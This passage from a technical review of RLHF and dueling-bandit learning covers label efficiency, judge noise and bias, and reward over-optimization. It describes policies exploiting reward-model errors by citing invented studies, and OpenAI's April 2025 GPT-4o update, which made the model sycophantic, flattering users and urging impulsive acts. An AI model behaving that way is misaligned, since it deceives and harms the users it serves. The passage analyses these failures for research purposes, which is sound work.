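- Offline RLHF collects all labels on responses from the starting model, then trains a reward model and the language model once.
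- Periodic RLHF retrains both from scratch after every 25,600 labels and collects the next labels on the improved model's responses.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels, and each time shows the judge a random two of 16 responses.
- Information-directed exploration does the same but shows the two responses whose comparison is most uncertain, according to an ensemble of 100 small networks.

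Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Active selection explains only part of this tenfold gain, because the two methods also differ in how often they update the language model. Even with random pairs, online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues plot both online methods but don't give the ratio between their label requirements. They say earlier active methods for language models achieved two- to fivefold gains, on a much narrower range of prompts.

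### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels with their method would match one billion labels with offline RLHF. They fit a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ labels,

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b},$$

and extend it. For offline RLHF, this means extrapolating from 200,000 labels to 5,000 times as many.

The prediction is very sensitive to the exponent $b$. For the advantage to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for offline RLHF. If that ratio were 1.8, the advantage at a million labels would be about 230 times, and if the exponents were equal, it would stay at 10 times.

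The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, the win rate over a fixed opponent has a ceiling below 100%, because the reward gap can't exceed $2B$. Dwaracherla and colleagues' curves had levelled off within 40,000 labels, although their language model was fixed. If either method has such a ceiling, the fitted curves will eventually be wrong. The measured gain of about tenfold is therefore much better supported than the projected one. Even the measured gain would be hard for independent groups to check, because Asghari and colleagues deliberately don't describe their algorithms in enough detail to reproduce the results.

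### Choosing the prompts as well

Developers who pay for labels can also choose which prompts to ask about. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm for this that uses each arm's Borda score, its chance of beating a random arm in the same context. The algorithm picks the context where the best arm's value is most uncertain, then compares the most promising arm there with a random arm.

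For linear rewards, they prove that the final policy's shortfall is of order $d/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, even in the worst context. This doesn't contradict the negative result of Scheid and colleagues, because here the learner picks the contexts.

Borda scores are nearly useless for language models because a random response is a random string of words. Suppose such strings have a reward of −15 and two sensible answers have rewards of 0 and 2. The first answer would lose to a random string once in 3.3 million duels and the second once in 24 million, so finding out which is better would take millions of labels. Mehta and colleagues therefore replaced this part of the algorithm in the version for language models, which uses DPO, selects data in batches and estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout). The theorem doesn't cover any of these changes.

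They tested this version on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with four datasets. They created two of the datasets themselves, one with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the other with requests for haikus. They report improvements of over 13% relative to baseline methods when labels are scarce.

### Where active selection added little

Some active methods beat random selection only on small models. Liu and colleagues reimplemented XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss, so that it could update after every batch. Its final win rate was slightly higher than that of random selection from the current model at one billion parameters, but it did worse at the two larger sizes. Another method, APL, selects pairs according to the reward difference implied by the language model's own probabilities. It needed many fewer labels than random selection at one billion parameters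 but did only about as well at 6.9 billion.

These results come from a group with a competing method, and other settings might have suited XPO better. Even so, they show that random pairs from a model that keeps improving are a strong baseline. One possible explanation, from the theory of greedy sampling, is that a language model that samples its responses already explores to some extent without an exploration bonus.

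Many comparisons don't use this baseline, so when an active online method beats offline training, the advantage may come entirely from the online updates. Liu and colleagues note that earlier experiments often ran only a few rounds of batch training, although the theorems behind the methods assume many rounds of interaction.

Selecting for uncertainty alone has had mixed results. It did worse than other methods in the experiment of Dwaracherla and colleagues, but Asghari and colleagues, a group with some of the same researchers, used almost the same rule in their most successful method. One plausible reason is that their language model improves during learning, so its 16 candidates are mostly good responses and information about any of them is useful. With a fixed model and 100 candidates, an uncertainty rule can use many labels on poor responses. A test of double Thompson sampling in the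 new setting would help settle the question, but Asghari and colleagues don't report one.

Researchers also disagree about whether the learner needs a separate reward model. *Active Direct Preference Optimization for Sample-Efficient Alignment*, or *ActiveDPO* (2025), criticises earlier methods with guarantees because they assume linear rewards or don't use the language model to select data. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods that update the language model without a reward model, and found that none could compete with their online method. The best of these was only somewhat better than offline RLHF. This is evidence against such methods in general, but not a direct test of *ActiveDPO*.

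### Over-optimization

A policy trained to maximize a learned reward can end up with a lower true reward, which researchers call over-optimization. This happens because training favors responses with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are high only because of estimation error.

Suppose a model's responses have true rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One response in a thousand also cites invented studies, which makes its true reward −5, but the reward model gives it 10. All other estimates are exact. If the learner samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest estimate, the averages are:

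| Responses sampled | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As responses were optimized more strongly against a small model, that model's estimated reward kept rising, while the judge's score, which served as the true reward, rose at first and then fell.

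In this example, only about one random pair in 500 includes a response with invented studies, so 20,000 labels on random pairs would include about 40 such duels. An online learner that overrates these responses soon selects them often, and their losses correct its estimate. This is a reason to collect labels during training, although it helps only if the reward model's features distinguish invented studies from real ones.

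Asghari and colleagues found that the win rate of earlier online RLHF methods collapses after some number of batches. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoids the collapse but leads to a lower win rate than their own method achieves. Their remedy, the affirmative nudge, adds a small constant to the weight that each response in a pair receives when the language model is updated. Normally, if the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, the update favours it with a weight of 0.3 and pushes the other response down with a weight of −0.3. With a constant of 0.05, the weights would be 0.35 and −0.25.

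They don't call this collapse over-optimization. The nudge changes how the language model learns, not the accuracy of the reward model, so its success suggests that the collapse has at least one cause besides over-optimization. Without the nudge, updates may move so much probability away from losing responses that some of it ends up on responses nobody has compared.

Their training also departs from the usual KL-regularized objective, because the penalty keeps the language model close to a moving average of its own recent weights rather than to a fixed reference model. The model can therefore drift far over time, and the logarithmic regret bounds for the usual objective don't apply.

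Over-optimization exposes a weakness in guarantees that rely on accurate uncertainty estimates. Proofs for optimistic and pessimistic learners both assume that the true reward lies within the learner's margin of error. In practice, that margin comes from disagreement within an ensemble whose members share the same features and labels. If those features don't distinguish real studies from invented ones, all the members will overrate responses that cite invented ones. Their disagreement might be 0.1 when their error is 15. A pessimistic learner would then subtract far too little from the estimated reward, and a learner that seeks uncertainty would not prioritize these responses for feedback.

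The joint-prediction test of Dwaracherla and colleagues shows that an ensemble's uncertainty can be informative on average. It doesn't show that the uncertainty is large enough on the few responses that strong optimization finds. A more direct test would compare the ensemble's margin with the judge's score on the responses the trained policy gives.

A simulated judge can also hide over-optimization, because the same judge provides the training labels and the final win rates. If the judge overrates answers that cite invented studies, a policy that invents them gets a high win rate and appears successful. The judge used by Dwaracherla and colleagues agreed with about 75% of held-out human choices. Some of the disagreement must come from inconsistent human labels, but some could come from flaws in the judge that a policy can exploit.

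### Win rates instead of regret

The language-model experiments by Dwaracherla et al., Liu et al. and Asghari et al. mainly report win rates against a fixed opponent, not the growth of cumulative regret. Liu et al. use the same definition of regret as the theory, and their comparison of response quality during learning comes closest to measuring it.

A win rate doesn't determine regret because regret also depends on the reward of the best available response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins 95% of its duels has a reward about 2.9 above its opponent's. If the best response is 3 above the opponent, the regret is about 0.1, but if it is 10 above, the regret is about 7.1. Regret can therefore be low or high while the win rate rises.

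With a simulated judge, experimenters could measure regret directly against a list of candidate responses. In the set-up of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the judge could score all 100 responses to a prompt, and the regret of a round would be the highest score minus the average score of the two offered responses. Experimenters could then add up the regret over the 40,000 queries to see whether it grows like $\sqrt T$, more slowly, or in proportion to $T$.

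The average regret of double Thompson sampling would probably grow in proportion to $T$, even if the learner had found the best response to every prompt, because the algorithm never compares a response with itself. If all ten networks agree on the best response, the algorithm tries 30 times to draw a different one and then picks the second response at random from the candidates. If a random candidate is on average 2 worse than the best, the average regret stays at about 1 per round. This does no harm with a simulated judge or paid annotators, but it prevents the learner from satisfying a sublinear bound on average regret.

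## Evidence from human judges and deployed systems

Unlike simulated judges, people contradict themselves, disagree with one another and react to things that have little to do with an answer's quality. Purely random errors only slow learning. But if the errors depend on the arms being compared, their order, or the person judging, the learner can settle on the wrong arm, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

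### Agreement between labels

If the better of two answers wins with probability $p$, two independent labels for that pair agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=1-2\sigma'(z),$$

where $z$ is the reward gap and the equality holds under the Bradley–Terry model. Agreement is 50% for equally good answers, 61% at a gap of 1, 79% at a gap of 2 and 91% at a gap of 3. The model doesn't predict any particular level, so an agreement rate can't confirm it. But the rate does show how informative the labels are, because the average slope of the link function is half the rate of disagreement.

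In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence in chatbots, one annotator tried weeks later to reproduce their own pairwise choices and matched 60% of them, compared with 64% when predicting other people's choices. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way to generate preference data, reports that human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples.

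The table converts these rates into reward gaps, as if all the pairs in a row had the same gap.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Win probability of the better response | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person after three days, all pairs (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Pairs first judged "much better" | 74% | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Pairs first judged "slightly better" | 59% | 0.71 | 0.9 |
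| Same person after some weeks (*AttuneBench*) | 60% | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Different people (*TaP*) | About 80% | 0.89 | 2.1 |

The samples are small, and with 75 comparisons the true rate behind the 68% could easily be 57% or 79%. Still, the typical comparison seems to be far from saturated. At 68% agreement, a label carries about 64% as much information about the gap as a label for two equally good answers, and at 80% agreement it carries 40%. Learning at these agreement rates is therefore slower by a factor of at most 2.5. However, the constant $\kappa$ depends on the most one-sided pair, which can't be reliably inferred from average agreement.

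Many of the proofs assume rewards between −1 and 1, which is hard to reconcile with the figure from *TaP*. The largest possible gap between two rewards is then 2, and at that gap labels agree 79% of the time. To match the figure, nearly every sample would have to compare the best possible answer with the worst. The real range is probably wider, which makes $\kappa$ larger and the guarantees weaker.

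If everyone shared one reward and their labels differed only because of random errors, people would agree with their own earlier labels no more often than with another person's. Measuring both rates of agreement on the same pairs would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. The rates in the table come from different tasks, so comparing them can't show this.

The amount of noise also depends on the instructions given to judges. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts compared each pair of responses to questions about images. After the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, the rate of non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. The steepness of the link function therefore depends partly on these instructions, although the linear proofs assume that the learner knows the steepness. Getting it wrong only rescales the rewards, which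 does little harm if the learner only has to pick the best arm. With a KL penalty, the error is permanent, because halving all the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the temperature.

### Automatic judges compared with people

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also tested whether automatic judges could replace the participants. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, a language model acting as judge predicted their choice 60% of the time, and pretrained reward models averaged 59%. Noisy labels can't explain such low scores, because the 74% retest rate for such pairs implies that a judge that always picked the response the person usually prefers would be right between 74% and 85% of the time, depending on how much the preference gap varies between pairs. A small reward model trained on other participants' labels reached 73%.

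The automatic judges were also biased toward the personalized response, choosing it much more often than people did. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized response in 39% of comparisons, the other response in 42%, and neither in the rest. A learner trained on these judges' choices would personalize more than users want, a permanent error that experiments with simulated judges can't detect.

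### Ratings without a stable opinion

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't express any preference. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, someone gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. When the same person rated two equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases.

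When people answer at random because they have no opinion, their labels flatten the link function and slow learning, but little is at stake if the choice is between two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues are more worried about errors that are biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

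Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. The paper counts two scores as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, so a person who rates everything above 85 can't be counted as inconsistent. A dueling learner would be unaffected if lenient raters gave every response a lower harm score, because it learns only from which of two responses people prefer. The bias leaves a permanent error in duels only if it changes that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

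### Do people's preferences form cycles?

If a latent reward explains the choices, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, a property psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity. The best-known evidence against it is an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. The chance of winning differed by only 1/24 between neighboring gambles, so people might ignore the difference and take the larger prize. It differed by 4/24 between the two gambles at the ends, enough to make the safer one attractive. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to cycles and had them compare each of the ten pairs 20 times. He concluded that individuals can behave intransitively.

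Later analyses have weakened this conclusion. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober pointed out in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a 1985 reanalysis had found only one statistically significant violation in Tversky's data. Their own test of the eight participants also found one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting datasets, both from the same student, significantly violated their model, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. *Risky decision making* lists other replications that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

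These results help the bandit proofs less than they seem to, because the test allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. She is perfectly consistent, and her choices pass the test, which requires that

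$$P(x,y)+P(y,z)-P(x,z)\le1,$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. But no fixed reward fits these choices. A learner that isn't told the day would make a permanent error if it assumed a latent reward. If the day is part of the context, the problem disappears.

More recent work has revived the case for genuine cycles. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. People choose slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they make the most errors, so errors tend to be slow. The paper proves that if a person chooses $x$ over $y$ within every time limit at least as often as the reverse, and more often for some limit, then every model in a broad class that fits these data implies that the person prefers $x$, whatever the shape of the noise. The method was applied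 to two lottery experiments with 60 and 30 participants. In one experiment, it could determine every preference in 21% of the possible cycles, and an average of 19% of those per person were genuinely nontransitive. In the other, the figures were 54% and 14%.

One participant chose a 41% chance of \$400 over a 38% chance of \$425 in 65% of trials, and chose the \$425 lottery over a 35% chance of \$450 in 90% of trials. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the participant should have chosen the \$400 lottery over the \$450 lottery 94% of the time, but did so only 40% of the time. It is uncertain whether these preferences form a true cycle, because the participant chose the \$450 lottery in only 12 of 20 trials, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often a quarter of the time. But even a true rate of 50% would be far below the predicted 94%.

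Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for people who compare the outputs of language models. The cyclic dataset in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) doesn't provide one, because its cycles were constructed by switching criteria, for instance preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. There is more evidence about the choices of language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes their cycles to a mixture of several consistent rankings, much like the professor's. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable models had fewer cycles. These findings are directly relevant when a language model provides the labels, but they are weak evidence about human raters.

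Pooling people's labels can create preference cycles even if no individual has any, as the ten-user example showed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a developer could keep the Bradley–Terry assumption valid by using only one person's labels, but would then waste everyone else's. The alternative is to drop the latent reward and aim for a von Neumann winner, which changes the benchmark.

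### One reward for many people

Most RLHF pipelines pool labels from many people and fit one reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what this model learns if the labels depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't an input to the model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

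They prove that the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score. The reason is short. Suppose all pairs are equally common and the model can give each answer $a$ any reward $\hat u(a)$. At the best fit, and leaving aside a small penalty, the predicted wins of each answer equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_bP(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The left side increases with an answer's fitted reward and the right side is proportional to its Borda score, so fitted reward and Borda score rank the answers in the same order.

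Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users slightly prefer an answer without this information, by a reward of 0.1, and that for the other 20% the information is worth 5. On average, including it is better by

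$$0.2\times5-0.8\times0.1=0.92.$$

If each user always picks the answer they prefer, the answer without the information wins 80% of duels. The fitted reward is 1.4 higher for that answer, so the learner leaves the information out. Its regret relative to users' average reward is 0.92 per round, no matter how many labels it collects.

Random errors in users' choices can improve this result when users with stronger preferences make fewer of them. If each user instead follows the Bradley–Terry model, the majority is nearly indifferent and picks the answer without the information only 52.5% of the time, while the minority almost always picks the one with it. The answer with the information then wins 58% of duels, and the learner correctly chooses it.

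Saturation limits this effect. If the majority's preference is worth 1 and the minority's is worth 10, including the information is better by 1.2 on average, but it wins only 42% of duels. The option the minority prefers can't win more than all the duels the minority judges, so a gap of 10 raises its win rate hardly more than a gap of 5 does.

The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the data, because adding answers can change the Borda winner. If users always pick the answer they prefer, this would happen after adding four answers that the majority ranks last and the minority ranks between the original two. The answer with the information would then win, with a Borda score of 84% to the other original answer's 80%.

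Siththaranjan and colleagues note that fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average reward instead. This only works if people use the scale in the same way, which the unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms make doubtful. They also note that Borda scores give raters a reason to lie. A user who wants the Pell Grant answer to win can vote against its strongest rival in every duel, even when the other option is worse. The proofs that allow for a limited number of flipped labels apply here, but a strategic group could easily exceed the limit.

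They propose estimating a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without using information about which group each label came from. Scoring responses by the low end of the distribution also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

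A learner often can't reconstruct the groups from pairwise labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that these labels do not identify the mix of preferences in a population. Suppose half the users rank three answers ABC and the other half CBA. The votes on each pair then split evenly. They also split evenly if half the users rank the answers BAC and the other half CAB, although B is nobody's favorite in the first population and A is nobody's favorite in the second. No number of anonymous duels can distinguish the two populations, but asking people for their favorite of the three would. Linking several labels from the same person would also help.

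Reward models may be least reliable where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.33 between reward-model scores and average human ratings over all responses. In four subsets of the most disputed responses, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.34. Part of the drop could be an artifact, because disputed responses tend to have middling average ratings, which are harder to tell apart.

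### How much the logistic link matters

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the standard basis for training reward models. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend its results but question whether it is necessary. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which both the Bradley–Terry model and an ordinary binary classifier do. They compared the two in more than 12,000 set-ups covering six language models and two datasets.

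Ranking responses in the right order is enough for a system that generates several and keeps the best. The KL-regularized objective also requires the right gaps between rewards, because the probability of a response depends on $e^{r/\tau}$. At a temperature of 1, with three responses that start out equally likely, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the best response a probability of 67%, while rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give it 94%.

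Ordinary preference data can hardly show whether the logistic function is the right link. It differs from the rescaled Gaussian link of the Thurstone–Mosteller model by less than one percentage point at every gap, and detecting such a difference on a single pair takes thousands of labels. But the two links differ a lot in relative terms when one answer is nearly certain to win. At a gap of 6, the worse answer wins one duel in 400 under the logistic link and one in about 4,700 under the rescaled Gaussian link. The size of $\kappa$ therefore depends on the part of the curve that data constrain least.

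People also sometimes click the wrong button, so the worse answer always has some chance of being chosen. If 1% of labels are slips, any gap above about 7 looks like a gap of roughly 4.6. A learner that doesn't allow for slips can also misjudge how much one quality matters relative to another. Suppose accuracy and brevity are both worth 1 per unit. Half the comparisons about accuracy involve a difference of 1 unit and half a difference of 10, while all comparisons about brevity involve a difference of 1 unit. With 1% slips and unlimited data, the logistic fit gives accuracy a weight of 0.61 and brevity a weight of 0.98. The learner permanently undervalues accuracy because, under its model, a single slip at a gap of 10 is so improbable that it outweighs many correct labels. Including the slip rate in the link function removes the error.

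### Order, length and time

In a side-by-side comparison, some people favor whichever answer they see first. Suppose this bias adds 0.5 to the first answer's perceived reward, so that it wins 62% of duels against an equally good answer. If the system shuffles the order, the bias averages out, but the link function becomes about 6% flatter near a reward gap of zero, which slows learning a little.

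A dueling learner does much worse if it always displays its current favorite first. A rival whose reward is 0.4 higher then wins only 47.5% of its duels, so the learner never replaces the favorite and cannot detect the mistake from the labels. The proofs rule this out by assuming that a label depends only on the reward gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite older psychological research in which the order of presentation changed people's choices. This position bias can also be large in language models that act as judges. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, six of the 20 models favored one position so strongly that an option placed there would win at least 76% of duels against an equally good option. Position bias can also produce false cycles. A judge that always picks the first option will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees the pairs as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A).

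Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias. If raters are impressed by long answers, the longer answer wins more often in either position, and the labels look the same as if users wanted more detail. Suppose every extra 100 words add 0.3 to the apparent reward and nothing to the real one. Then 300 words of padding add 0.9, enough to outscore an answer whose real reward is 0.8 higher. The learner would keep padding its answers unless the developer corrects for length, and the data can't determine how large that correction should be. Too strong a correction would penalize useful detail.

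Changes in people's judgments over time can violate the assumption of a fixed reward. If a person's opinion fluctuates from day to day around a stable average, repeated labels still identify the average, but the learner needs more of them. If opinions instead drift in one direction, for example because users grow tired of a style they once liked, old labels mislead the learner. The retest studies can't distinguish these cases, because they compare only two points in time and don't report whether the changes had a common direction. A learner could discard old labels, but it would then have to keep exploring, and its regret would grow in proportion to $T$ if the drift never stopped.

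### Interleaved search results

Yue and Joachims designed their algorithm for mixed lists of search results, which are a partial solution to biased labels. Mixing results this way is called interleaving. A common version alternates between the two rankings, each time adding the ranking's best result that isn't yet on the list, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first. Each click counts as a vote for the ranking that supplied the result.

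The coin toss corrects for position bias. If users always clicked the top result without reading it, each ranking would receive half the votes, and the comparison would correctly end in a tie. Differences between people also largely cancel, because the same users see both rankings. The remaining error is mostly random noise, which only slows learning. If the two rankings are nearly identical, few clicks can distinguish them.

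Interleaving also reduces the loss from exploration. A user who sees results from a good ranking and a bad one in the same list can skip the bad results, so the loss is closer to weak regret than to average regret. When a chatbot shows two long answers side by side, users have more to read, and the chatbot can't easily mix the answers sentence by sentence.

A click shows only that a result looked promising. A page with a misleading title can attract clicks even if it disappoints everyone who opens it, and interleaving does not correct this. The latent reward in this case is the attractiveness of the title, so a learner with sublinear regret would learn to choose the pages with the most attractive titles.

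### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same problem occurred on a much larger scale with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The company changed the system prompt on the night of April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

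Among other changes, the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

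The usual checks did not stop the release. OpenAI tested the new model with a small share of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Most offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision wrong.

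The theory's important assumption is that the label reflects the reward the developer cares about. Users reacted honestly to answers, but their reactions weren't a good measure of whether the answers helped them. A policy could have had almost no regret measured by approval but large regret measured by users' interests. More labels or a more efficient learning algorithm would have made this worse by leading to the most agreeable answers sooner. Unlike over-optimization of a learned reward model, this failure doesn't require any estimation error.

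The episode isn't a controlled test of that explanation, because the update combined several changes, including some to how the model used memory, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Thumbs ratings also score one answer at a time, so they are not duels, although the tests before release included side-by-side comparisons.

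Some of the harm may also have come from serving very different people with one model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users and acknowledges that a single default can't suit all of them. Validation that most users find pleasant could be dangerous for a few, as in the Pell Grant example, and an average of thumbs ratings would hide this. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if user tests look good.
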